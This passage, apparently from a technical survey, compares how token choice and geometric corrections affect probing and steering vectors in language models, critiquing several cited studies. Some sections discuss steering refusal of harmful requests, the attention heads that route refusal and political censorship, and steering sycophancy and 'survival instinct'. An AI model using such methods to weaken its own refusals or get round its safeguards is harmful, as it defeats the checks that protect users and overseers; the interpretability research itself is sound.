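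The ranking also depended on the model. The last token scored higher than the mean in Llama-3.1-8B (0.777 vs. 0.767) but lower in Mistral-7B (0.751 vs. 0.768). A rule that gives less weight to common words scored only 0.606. Common words, or the hidden states at their positions, therefore seem to hold much of the information that identifies these concepts.

Agarwal concludes that the method of building a direction matters more than the pooling rule, because methods differed by 0.15 and pooling rules by 0.016. But the 0.15 is the gap between the best and worst methods, while the 0.016 is the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.28. The 0.15 also depends on a single poor method, a version of the one Zou and colleagues proposed. Without it, the other three methods are within 0.032 of each other. The mean difference and logistic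 regression differ by only 0.006, so pooling may well matter more to someone choosing between those two.

The choice of texts may have mattered more than either. The five undetectable concepts, such as hedging and causation, all use rewritten pairs. None of the six easy concepts does, and four of those six take their positive and negative texts from quite different sources. For academic tone, the positive texts are abstracts of scientific papers and the negative ones are Reddit posts. A probe could score well there by detecting the source, and averaging over a whole passage probably makes the source easier to detect.

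Agarwal describes the five hard concepts as close to chance and attributes the failure to the model's representations. But causation averaged 0.389 and hedging 0.405, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance with about 1,400 texts per concept. If cross-validation put the two versions of a passage into different folds, a probe could learn the passage's topic from one version and give the other the wrong label. That would push scores below 0.5 even if the hidden states did contain the concept.

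Reading the last token generally worked better than pooling across tokens in Sadeghi and Becker (2026), *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, whose main experiment compares probing directions with steering directions. They tested three instruction-tuned models on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative reviews. Reading the last token gave an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.983. Mean pooling lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment. Max pooling lowered it by 0.043 to 0.101 for both tasks in all three models. After correction for multiple tests, the last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

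Sadeghi and Becker left special tokens out of their averages, so the start marker cannot have caused the small losses from mean pooling. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review, which would explain why averaging does no harm for sentiment. The larger losses from max pooling are weaker evidence about max pooling itself, because the probe's direction was fitted at the last token and then applied to every other token. They point out that a direction fitted on all the tokens might do better.

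Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, found no single best rule for which tokens to read. They trained probes to recognise sentences about environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. Reading the last token worked best for environmental sentences, while max pooling worked best for social and governance sentences.

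They also tested whether a probe can measure how much of a text is about a topic. They assembled paragraphs of ten sentences, varied how many were on topic, and correlated that number with the probe's score. Across four models and three topics, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 with mean pooling. With the pooling rule that had been most accurate on single sentences, it was between 0.61 and 0.89. The algebra favours the mean here, because the score of an average is the average of the token scores:

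$$w\cdot\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w\cdot h_t$$

Each additional sentence on the topic raises this average. Adding irrelevant sentences would lower the score, because it is a share.

### Which tokens give a useful steering vector

A hidden state that reveals a concept may still be a poor source for a vector that makes a model express that concept. Ye and colleagues studied 20 behaviours in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours included mentioning coffee, writing angrily, refusing to answer and talking nonsense. They built each vector from 16 source texts and kept the intervention the same.

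The table gives the steering success rates. The first column of results averages over models and methods of building the vector. The other two are for Gemma, one using a mean difference as the vector and the other using a plain average over texts that show or request the behaviour.

| Source text | Tokens read | All models and methods | Gemma, mean difference | Gemma, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
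| Prompt | Last | 0.476 | 0.767 | 0.206 |
| Prompt | Mean | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.331 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.248 | 0.637 | 0.315 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.426 | 0.786 | 0.361 |
| Answer | Last | 0.216 | 0.496 | 0.302 |
| Answer | Mean | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.277 |

Overall, the last token of a prompt worked best, and the mean over an answer that already shows the behaviour worked worst. The order changed with the method, though, and with a mean difference in Gemma, the mean over prompt and answer did slightly better than the last prompt token. The plain average of one set of texts never exceeded 0.361, which fits the prediction that such an average retains the shared offset.

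Which token works better also depends on the behaviour. For refusal, a mean-difference vector in Gemma succeeded 54% of the time when it came from the last token of the prompt, and 4% when it came from the last token of the prompt and answer together. For nonsense, the rates were 89% and 97%.

The length leak is unlikely to explain why answers made poor sources. The vector of an answer's last token does not include the first token's vector, yet on average it worked almost as badly as the mean.

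Ye and colleagues tried many layers and strengths for each vector and reported the best result, which exaggerates the rates. When they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the last prompt token still beat the answer mean by 0.20 to 0.29. A second judge model was far more lenient, giving Gemma a rate of 0.685 for the answer mean compared with the first judge's 0.281, but the answer mean was still the worst of the sources it scored. The order of the sources is therefore more reliable than the rates.

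### States just before a behaviour

Ye and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing what a model has just written from what it is about to write. An execution-boundary state is the hidden state immediately before the model produces or continues a behaviour. On their account, this state contains the preparation for the behaviour, while a later state may only record that the behaviour happened.

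To test this, they wrote prompts that stop just before the target. For the concept "dog", the prompt contains an instruction to mention dogs, three example exchanges, and a reply that breaks off after "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors taken from the last token of these prompts succeeded 39% of the time in Llama, 64% in Qwen and 63% in Gemma. Vectors averaged over all the tokens succeeded 30%, 53% and 55% of the time. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the choice of tokens.

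However, ending the prompt just before the target is not enough. Without the instruction, prompts with the same kind of examples and an unfinished reply succeeded only 16% to 28% of the time, and averaging over all their tokens worked slightly better than reading the last token. Ye and colleagues suggest that the examples alone may not reliably prepare the model to produce the target. This explanation is plausible, and it means that researchers cannot identify a useful state from its position alone.

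They also used 16 tasks with a single correct answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the model has written "small", the task is finished. Vectors read before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that contained it. But the texts with answers had no instruction or examples, and the researchers averaged over the tokens in those texts. The comparison therefore changed the context and the pooling rule as well as the position relative to the answer.

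A projection test looked for boundary information inside the answer-based vectors. For each behaviour, Ye and colleagues computed a direction $u$ from boundary states and removed it from a vector $v$ that came from the mean over an answer, with or without its prompt:

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

For vectors from prompts and answers, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. For vectors from answers alone, it fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Part of the answer-based vectors' effect therefore came from a component they shared with the boundary states. That component may represent preparation, but it could equally represent the behaviour itself, because the direction $u$ comes from prompts about the same behaviour. Removing it would weaken $v$ in either case, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

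### Subtracting the end of the prompt

A boundary state also contains the chat format, the last question and the beginning of the reply. Ye and colleagues remove these with tail subtraction. They run the model on the full prompt and again on its tail, which keeps only the last question and the unfinished reply, and subtract one last-token state from the other:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{tail}}$$

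The cosine between the full state and the tail state was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so a large part of the full state was mostly unrelated to the target. The next table lists success rates for vectors averaged over prompts.

| Model | Target prompts only | Minus neutral or opposite prompts | Minus matched tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
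| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction is a form of pair matching, and matching matters more with 16 prompts than with a larger set. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference between two unmatched set means is 4.2 with 100 texts per set and 10.6 with 16. Much of this variation cancels when both texts in a pair end in the same question and the same words.

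The full prompt has an instruction and three exchanges that the tail lacks, so its last token comes much later. The vector therefore includes any effect of position on the hidden state, along with any general effect of having more context. The vectors still steered well. A component that tracks a surface feature evidently need not harm steering much, as the earlier calculation with a noisy coordinate suggested, although it could mislead a probe.

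### Tokens of the chat template

Even tokens with no content of their own can give very different vectors. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt asked for thoughts on a general statement, and half began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who fears marriage. All the prompts ended with the same four template tokens, which announce the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break.

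The researchers used the same supervised method to build a vector from each of the four tokens. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer. "Topophiles" are characters who love a particular place.

| Token read | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
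| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Moving the reading position by two tokens lowered the result for fears from 74.5% to 10.3%. A researcher who read only the closing marker, as earlier work on this benchmark did, would have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. Four other methods, including the mean difference, showed a similar pattern.

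These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the boundary account. The line break is the last token before the answer, yet on average it did worse than the opening marker three tokens earlier. The line break was almost perfect for moods but nearly useless for fears. The model may prepare different kinds of behaviour at different tokens, or copy the instruction to only some template tokens.

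In the last row of the table, the choice of token varies by layer. At layer $\ell$, Davarmanesh and colleagues take the template token that pays the most attention to the $P$ tokens of the instruction in any prompt $p$:

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $j$. The average of 78.2% is higher than any fixed token reached, and higher than the 73.5% that would result from picking the best fixed token for each type of concept in hindsight. Most of the gain over 73.5% comes from the experts.

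They also tried choosing the token whose hidden state differed most between prompts with and without the instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that some of the difference comes from position, because the instruction makes a prompt longer and every template token comes later in prompts that include it. Choosing by attention gives a better token but does not remove this positional difference from the vector.

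### Why the rankings conflict

A probe can detect a concept from any trace of it in the hidden state, including a record of words the model has already read, whereas a steering vector has to change the words that come next. This may be why some of the best rules for detection in Agarwal's benchmark hardly steered at all. The benchmark cannot rank the rules for steering because most of them differed by only 0.005 to 0.015 on its steering measure, which is close to the random variation in generated text.

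In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared the hidden states of prompt tokens with those of tokens the model generates. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to similar images, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The average hidden state over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single generated token. The average over the prompt scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end.

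Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the context available to each token. An early prompt token can attend to almost none of the caption, so including it dilutes the average. Every generated token can attend to the whole caption, and different tokens contribute different details. Length and massive activations are unlikely to explain the result, because every generated text had 128 tokens and the researchers capped the largest values before comparing vectors.

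The steering results partly follow a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues found that the last token beat the mean for prompts alone, and the mean beat the last token for prompts and answers together. In an angry answer, most tokens come just before more angry words, so an average over the answer includes many boundary states, while no more words follow the last token of a finished answer. By this reasoning, the mean should also do better for answers without their prompts, but there the last token did slightly better on average. The passages in Agarwal's benchmark are mostly excerpts of human writing with no request at the end, so their last token does not come just before a reply either. The answers that Sadeghi and Becker used differ in that a reader may not know whether one is true until its final words.

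The source of an answer can also matter. When Qwen3-14B processed text written by another model, averaging over more tokens first improved the match with the images and then reduced it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other model's factual errors conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. If so, a vector built from answers written by people or another model may differ from one built from the model's own answers, even at the same token positions.

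Refusal is the clearest example of why one choice of token may not serve both purposes, because recognising a sensitive request and then choosing a response are separate steps. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes recognised politically sensitive prompts with at least 93.8% accuracy in four models that responded to them very differently. For example, Qwen2.5-7B mostly produced propaganda, while GLM-4-9B mostly gave accurate answers. Frank also cites work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal.

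In Qwen3-8B, starting a refusal and strengthening it seem to depend on different tokens. Frank identified an attention head in a middle layer that helps start a refusal, and several later heads that strengthen it. On politically sensitive prompts, the first head attended mainly to the sensitive word, while the later heads attended mainly to formatting and to tokens at particular positions. Disabling the first head weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested, so those five depend on it at least in part.

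This pattern comes from political censorship in one model. Attention weights also show only which tokens a head attends to, not what information it takes from them. If harmful requests work the same way, a vector extracted at the dangerous word would mostly represent the topic, while one extracted at the template tokens would mostly represent the refusal.

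## Steering experiments that correct the geometry

After choosing which tokens to read, a researcher can still alter the steering vector, for example by subtracting the offset, shrinking the large coordinates or deleting part of the vector. In theory, centring should matter only for vectors built from one set of texts, and a covariance correction should help probes more than it helps steering. Results from experiments on running models mostly match these predictions, although some corrections work for reasons that have little to do with anisotropy.

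### Subtracting the average hidden state

The simplest steering vector is the average hidden state of texts that show the wanted behaviour. This is convenient for a target such as fantasy stories, which have no obvious opposite to subtract. But this average keeps the whole offset that hidden states share. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) proposed removing the offset by subtracting the average hidden state of a sample of ordinary text, which they call mean-centring.

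Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors in GPT-2 XL for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the words that each vector promoted most. Without centring, all three vectors promoted the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

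In another experiment, GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments from their first halves. Steering with the centred average of hidden states from affectionate texts written by GPT-3.5 produced the least toxic and most positive continuations. It did better than the same average without centring and an earlier method that subtracts the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". In a test on stories, steering towards a genre made its typical words more frequent than in an unsteered model's output, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of centring.

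The clearest figures come from six simple word tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the French for an English word. The researchers averaged the last-token states of prompts with worked examples and added this steering vector to prompts without examples. At layer 15 of GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, average accuracy was 29.2% without centring and 45.7% with it. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) later repeated the comparison with the best settings and layer for each method. With centring, accuracy at naming capital cities rose from 32.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy at capitalising a word rose only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

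Differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict how much centring helped, although Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest. At some layers it did not help at all. A centred vector is still a mean difference, with ordinary text as the comparison set. The affectionate texts all came from GPT-3.5, so their centred average presumably contained some of GPT-3.5's style as well as affection.

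Centring hidden states does not change the mean difference between two opposite sets. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text and images with the same weights in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, two random hidden states had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same medium and 0.65 if one came from text and the other from an image. Zeng and colleagues centred the states before comparing them, but they note that this leaves the steering vectors unchanged. Each vector is the average difference between paired inputs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", so the subtracted mean cancels.

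Text and images also have different offsets in UniAR. On average, happy images lay over ten times as far from happy sentences as from sad images. Subtracting the sad mean from the happy mean within each medium removes that medium's offset, and the resulting text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.47. Over eight concepts, such vectors worked across media despite the large offset. Text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on text.

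In a second model, Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were almost orthogonal for every concept except colour, yet on average the text vectors steered images slightly better than the image vectors. The image vectors were weak in that model, so they were easy to match. Still, a low cosine between two steering vectors evidently does not mean they have different effects.

### From the best probe to the mean difference

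Centring does nothing about coordinates with large variance. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether correcting for those improves steering, using 14 directions that run from a strongly corrected probe to the plain mean difference $v$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

Here $S$ is the within-class covariance. A small $\lambda$ applies most of the Fisher discriminant's correction, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves $v$ unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and several thousand in Gemma-3-12B.

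The formula multiplies the part of $v$ along a principal component with variance $e$ by $\lambda/(e+\lambda)$, up to a common factor. At $\lambda = \tau$, this leaves 1% of the part along a component with 100 times the average variance and 50% of the part along a component with average variance. At $\lambda = 100\tau$, it leaves 50% and 99%, so the correction affects only the directions with the highest variance.

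The third model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the concepts were truthfulness and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering score was the rise in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the rise in the log-odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

A direction can get a high score just by disturbing the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each intervention changed the next-token probabilities on a set $N$ of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences:

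$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Each direction was tested at the strength that gave the same $K$. The last three columns of the table give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Effect at $\lambda=\tau$ | Effect of best direction | Best direction, same texts |
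|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

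Probing always worked best with a strong correction, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering always worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction that worked well as a probe worked poorly as a steering vector. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on reviews not used to choose it.

That gain depends heavily on the text used to compute the directions. In the main experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only its first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The ratio of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is misleading because its denominator, the effect of the mean difference, is very small. That effect dropped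 from 0.56 to 0.19 when the new prompts left out an instruction.

The gap between probing and steering was much more robust. It remained in all six cases when the texts were the same, and in the four cases where rotating the hidden state instead of adding to it produced the same side effect. It also appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of two concepts, three models and ten layers. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. These 60 results are far from independent because they share the same models and texts.

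The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether a model could answer a question. Steering from answerable towards unanswerable questions made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model had given varying wrong answers, the mean difference raised abstention by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for probing raised it by 32, 28 and 18. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by at most 9, so the increase was mostly specific to the concept.

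### Why a better probe can steer worse

Suppose politeness shifts two coordinates by 2 each, and their standard deviations within each class are 1 and 10. The mean difference is $(2, 2)$. Used as a probe, this direction separates the classes by only 0.4 standard deviations, because the second coordinate adds a lot of noise to the score. The Fisher direction is $(2, 0.02)$, which nearly ignores the second coordinate and separates the classes by 2.0 standard deviations.

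The second coordinate may be worth keeping for steering, because politeness changes it and later layers may respond to it. The Fisher direction leaves it almost unchanged and has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean difference. If the model's behaviour depends only on movement along the mean difference, a push along the Fisher direction has 71% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference. This is a practical consequence of Haufe's distinction between a filter and a pattern.

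Sadeghi and Becker used the same idea to predict their steering curves:

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } v} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_v}\,\cos(w_\lambda, v)$$

Here $a_\lambda$ and $a_v$ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the permitted side effect. The probing directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and within the side-effect limit they could be applied at only 1.3 to 1.5 times its strength. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions.

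The prediction was too low for Gemma, whose mean difference contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers it. This mean difference was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it steered well, so its failure as a probe was not a reason to discard it as a steering vector. The earlier calculation with a noisy coordinate gave the same pattern.

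Probes and steering vectors need different conversion rules when moved between models, just as they do under a change of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on neutral text and converted probes and steering vectors by their respective rules. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC, and mean-difference steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. When they converted probes by the rule for steering vectors, the four transfers into Gemma scored near chance. The maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

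The steering scores for truthfulness and sentiment all measure changes in probability, so they do not show whether the generated answers would have been more truthful or stayed readable.

### Keeping the high-variance directions

Conceptors do nearly the opposite of a covariance correction. A conceptor is a matrix that Postmus and Abreu compute from the hidden states $X$ of $n$ example prompts and multiply with the model's own hidden state:

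$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X, \qquad \tilde h = \beta\, C h$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much of a hidden state passes through the conceptor, and $\beta$ rescales the result. The conceptor preserves directions along which the example states are large and suppresses the rest. The best value found, $\alpha = 0.1$, makes the added constant 100. The conceptor then keeps 90% of a state's component along a direction where the example states have a mean square of 900, but only 1% where the mean square is 1.

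On the word tasks, conceptors did better than adding a vector in both models tested, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, replacing a centred vector with a conceptor raised accuracy from 31.2% to 52.1% on antonyms and from 34.3% to 59.0% on English–French translation. Centring improved the conceptors by at most 3.7 points, probably because the offset is one of the largest directions in $R$. The conceptor therefore keeps the offset that the hidden state already has, whereas an uncentred vector adds more of it.

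This is good evidence that large directions need not harm steering, at least when the answer is one word and all the examples share a format. A conceptor would preserve the format of the examples along with the task, and in an open-ended answer it might suppress things the model needs. Postmus and Abreu leave its effect on general abilities for further research. The comparison also favors the conceptor, which is more flexible because it uses a whole matrix and has one more constant to tune.

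### The length of the steered state

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Some newer methods rotate the state instead and keep its length fixed, on the assumption that length carries no information about concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the two parts separately with

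$$\tilde h = \beta\, r\,\big(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; u\big)$$

In this formula, $r$ is the original length, $s$ is the steering direction and $u$ is the direction of the rest of the hidden state. The cosine between the steered state and $s$, $\gamma$, sets the target angle, and $\beta$ changes only the length.

The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of a hidden state were about as accurate as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length were near chance.

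The length of the hidden state still affected text quality. With a strong rotation ($\gamma = 0.7$), raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 points. The best length may be greater still, since 1.2 was the highest value tested. Adding a vector, with its strength chosen for each token to reach the same angle, also did less damage than rotation at constant length. At $\gamma = 0.7$, that method makes a state that starts orthogonal to $s$ 40% longer.

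Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for the other information a model needs. This explanation is incomplete, because RMSNorm divides the state by its length, so the next layer receives the same input whatever $\beta$ is. The length can matter only later, when each layer adds its update to the unnormalised state, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

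Massive activations are another possible explanation. Rotating the first token's hidden state to $\gamma = 0.7$ at constant length would shrink its massive values to about 71% of their original size, so the late layers that normally cancel them would overshoot. Adding a vector leaves these values mostly intact. Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would show whether massive activations are involved.

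Extra length did not always help. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at the same strength to every token's hidden state, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

Length is also an awkward unit for comparing steering strength across models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, hidden states had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Even when they measured strength relative to these lengths, they had to steer Gemma a tenth as strongly as the other two models to keep the side effects comparable.

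### Directions that disturb the output

Variance measures how much hidden states differ between texts, not how strongly the output reacts when someone changes them. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the reaction directly. They chose a token that would begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and computed the second derivatives of its average loss with respect to the steering vector:

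$$H = \nabla_v^2\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x, v)\big]$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions of highest curvature, along which the effect of a push changes fastest as the push grows. Azizi and colleagues estimated the top 15 from 12 prompts and removed their components from the mean difference. This removed only 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original.

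The cleaned vector did better than the mean difference in all 25 tests of generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Unsteered Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The mean difference was meant to increase this rate but lowered it to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%.

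The mean difference was a weak baseline. It came from only 20 pairs of texts, and in three of the four tasks it pushed the first generated token the wrong way in at least one model. The cleaned vector also disturbed Llama's next-token probabilities three to four times less, so some of its advantage may come from gentler steering. A comparison at equal side effect, like Sadeghi and Becker's, would separate the benefit of gentler steering from that of cleaning the vector. Gentler steering cannot explain the refusal result in Qwen, though, because weakening a push in the wrong direction should bring the rate back towards 78%, not above it.

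Azizi and colleagues also argue that the high-curvature directions work against the intended behaviour. Steering with only the high-curvature part of the vector made the undesired token more probable than the desired one in 53% to 100% of cases. But random directions did the same in 60% to 86% of cases in most settings, so this is weak evidence that high-curvature directions are especially harmful.

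The 15 directions of highest curvature barely overlapped with the 15 directions of highest variance. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces would give. Deleting the top principal components would therefore not have removed the directions that caused problems, and this method's success does not support the idea that anisotropy harms steering vectors.

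### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use one to filter hidden states before computing a steering vector. They keep the $k$ features whose average activity differs most between the two sets of texts, set the others to zero, and add back the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder could not reproduce. Since the decoder is linear, the filtered mean difference is

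$$v' = v - \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} \Delta a_j\, d_j$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the difference in average activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is that feature's direction.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the share of answers showing the target behaviour, minus the share without steering. They report that filtering generally helps, but they compare the best of four values of $k$ with the single unfiltered vector. Filtering looks less favourable when their results are averaged over the six concepts for each fixed $k$.

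| Vector | Unfiltered | $k=1{,}000$ | $k=2{,}000$ | $k=5{,}000$ | $k=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Each prompt accounts for two percentage points of a single concept's score, so the gains for the mean difference are small and irregular. For linear probes, every fixed $k$ lowered the average.

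Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders learn to reproduce hidden states with few active features, and that this objective does not train them to identify which features matter. They also note that one concept may be spread over several features, so a filter could keep some and discard others. A more basic objection is that the filter selects features by how much they differ between the two sets of texts. If the polite texts are longer, a feature that responds to length will also differ strongly and the filter will keep it, so the method cannot separate politeness from length when the two occur together.

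### The corrections compared

The experiments used different models, tasks and scores, so the sizes of the effects in this table are not comparable between rows.

| Correction | What it removes or changes | When it can matter | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring an average of one set | The shared offset | There is no opposite set to subtract | Accuracy on six word tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7% |
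| Centring before a mean difference | Nothing, if both sets have the same offset | Comparing hidden states by cosine | Leaves the steering vector unchanged |
| Strong covariance correction ($\lambda=\tau$) | Most of the vector's part in high-variance directions | Probing | Truthfulness steering fell to 21–64% of the mean difference's effect |
| Mild covariance correction ($10\tau$ to $316\tau$) | Part of the vector in the few most variable directions | Possibly sentiment, in some models | Sentiment gained 27–56%, but between −1% and 31% with the same texts |
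| Conceptor | Directions in which the example states are small | Short tasks with uniform examples | Antonyms reached 52.1%, against 31.2% for a centred vector |
| 20% more length after rotation | The fixed length of the hidden state | Strong rotations | Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8 |
| Removing high-curvature directions | 1–5% of the vector's squared length | The vector makes the output erratic | Better than the mean difference in 25 of 25 tests |
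| Sparse-autoencoder filter | Features that differ little between the two sets | Random noise in a mean difference | Average success changed by −0.7 to +3.6 points for mean differences and −1.0 to −5.0 for probes |

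## Tests that change the wording and keep the concept

To test whether a steering vector follows the concept, a researcher can change the format, language or style of the prompts while keeping the concept the same, then check whether the direction stays the same and still steers the model.

### Confounds in a perfectly even space

A direction can fail this test even if the hidden states have no shared offset and have equal variance in every direction, in which case neither centring nor the Fisher correction would help. Suppose politeness moves the hidden state by 1 along one axis, and a change of template moves it by 2 along a perpendicular axis. If every polite text uses one template and every other text uses the other, the mean difference is $v = (1, 2)$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with the politeness axis.

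If each template instead appeared in half of the polite texts and half of the others, its contribution would cancel and leave $(1, 0)$. Training on both sentence types had a similar benefit in Karlekar and colleagues' experiment on plural subjects.

The cosine between two directions does not reliably show whether both contain the concept. The vectors $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$ both contain the full politeness shift, but different confounds reduce their cosine to 0.2. Unrelated directions can also have a high cosine just because they share one large coordinate. To interpret the cosine, a researcher needs to know how similar vectors for unrelated concepts are in the same format, and how much a vector changes between samples of the same prompts.

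### Function vectors and concept vectors

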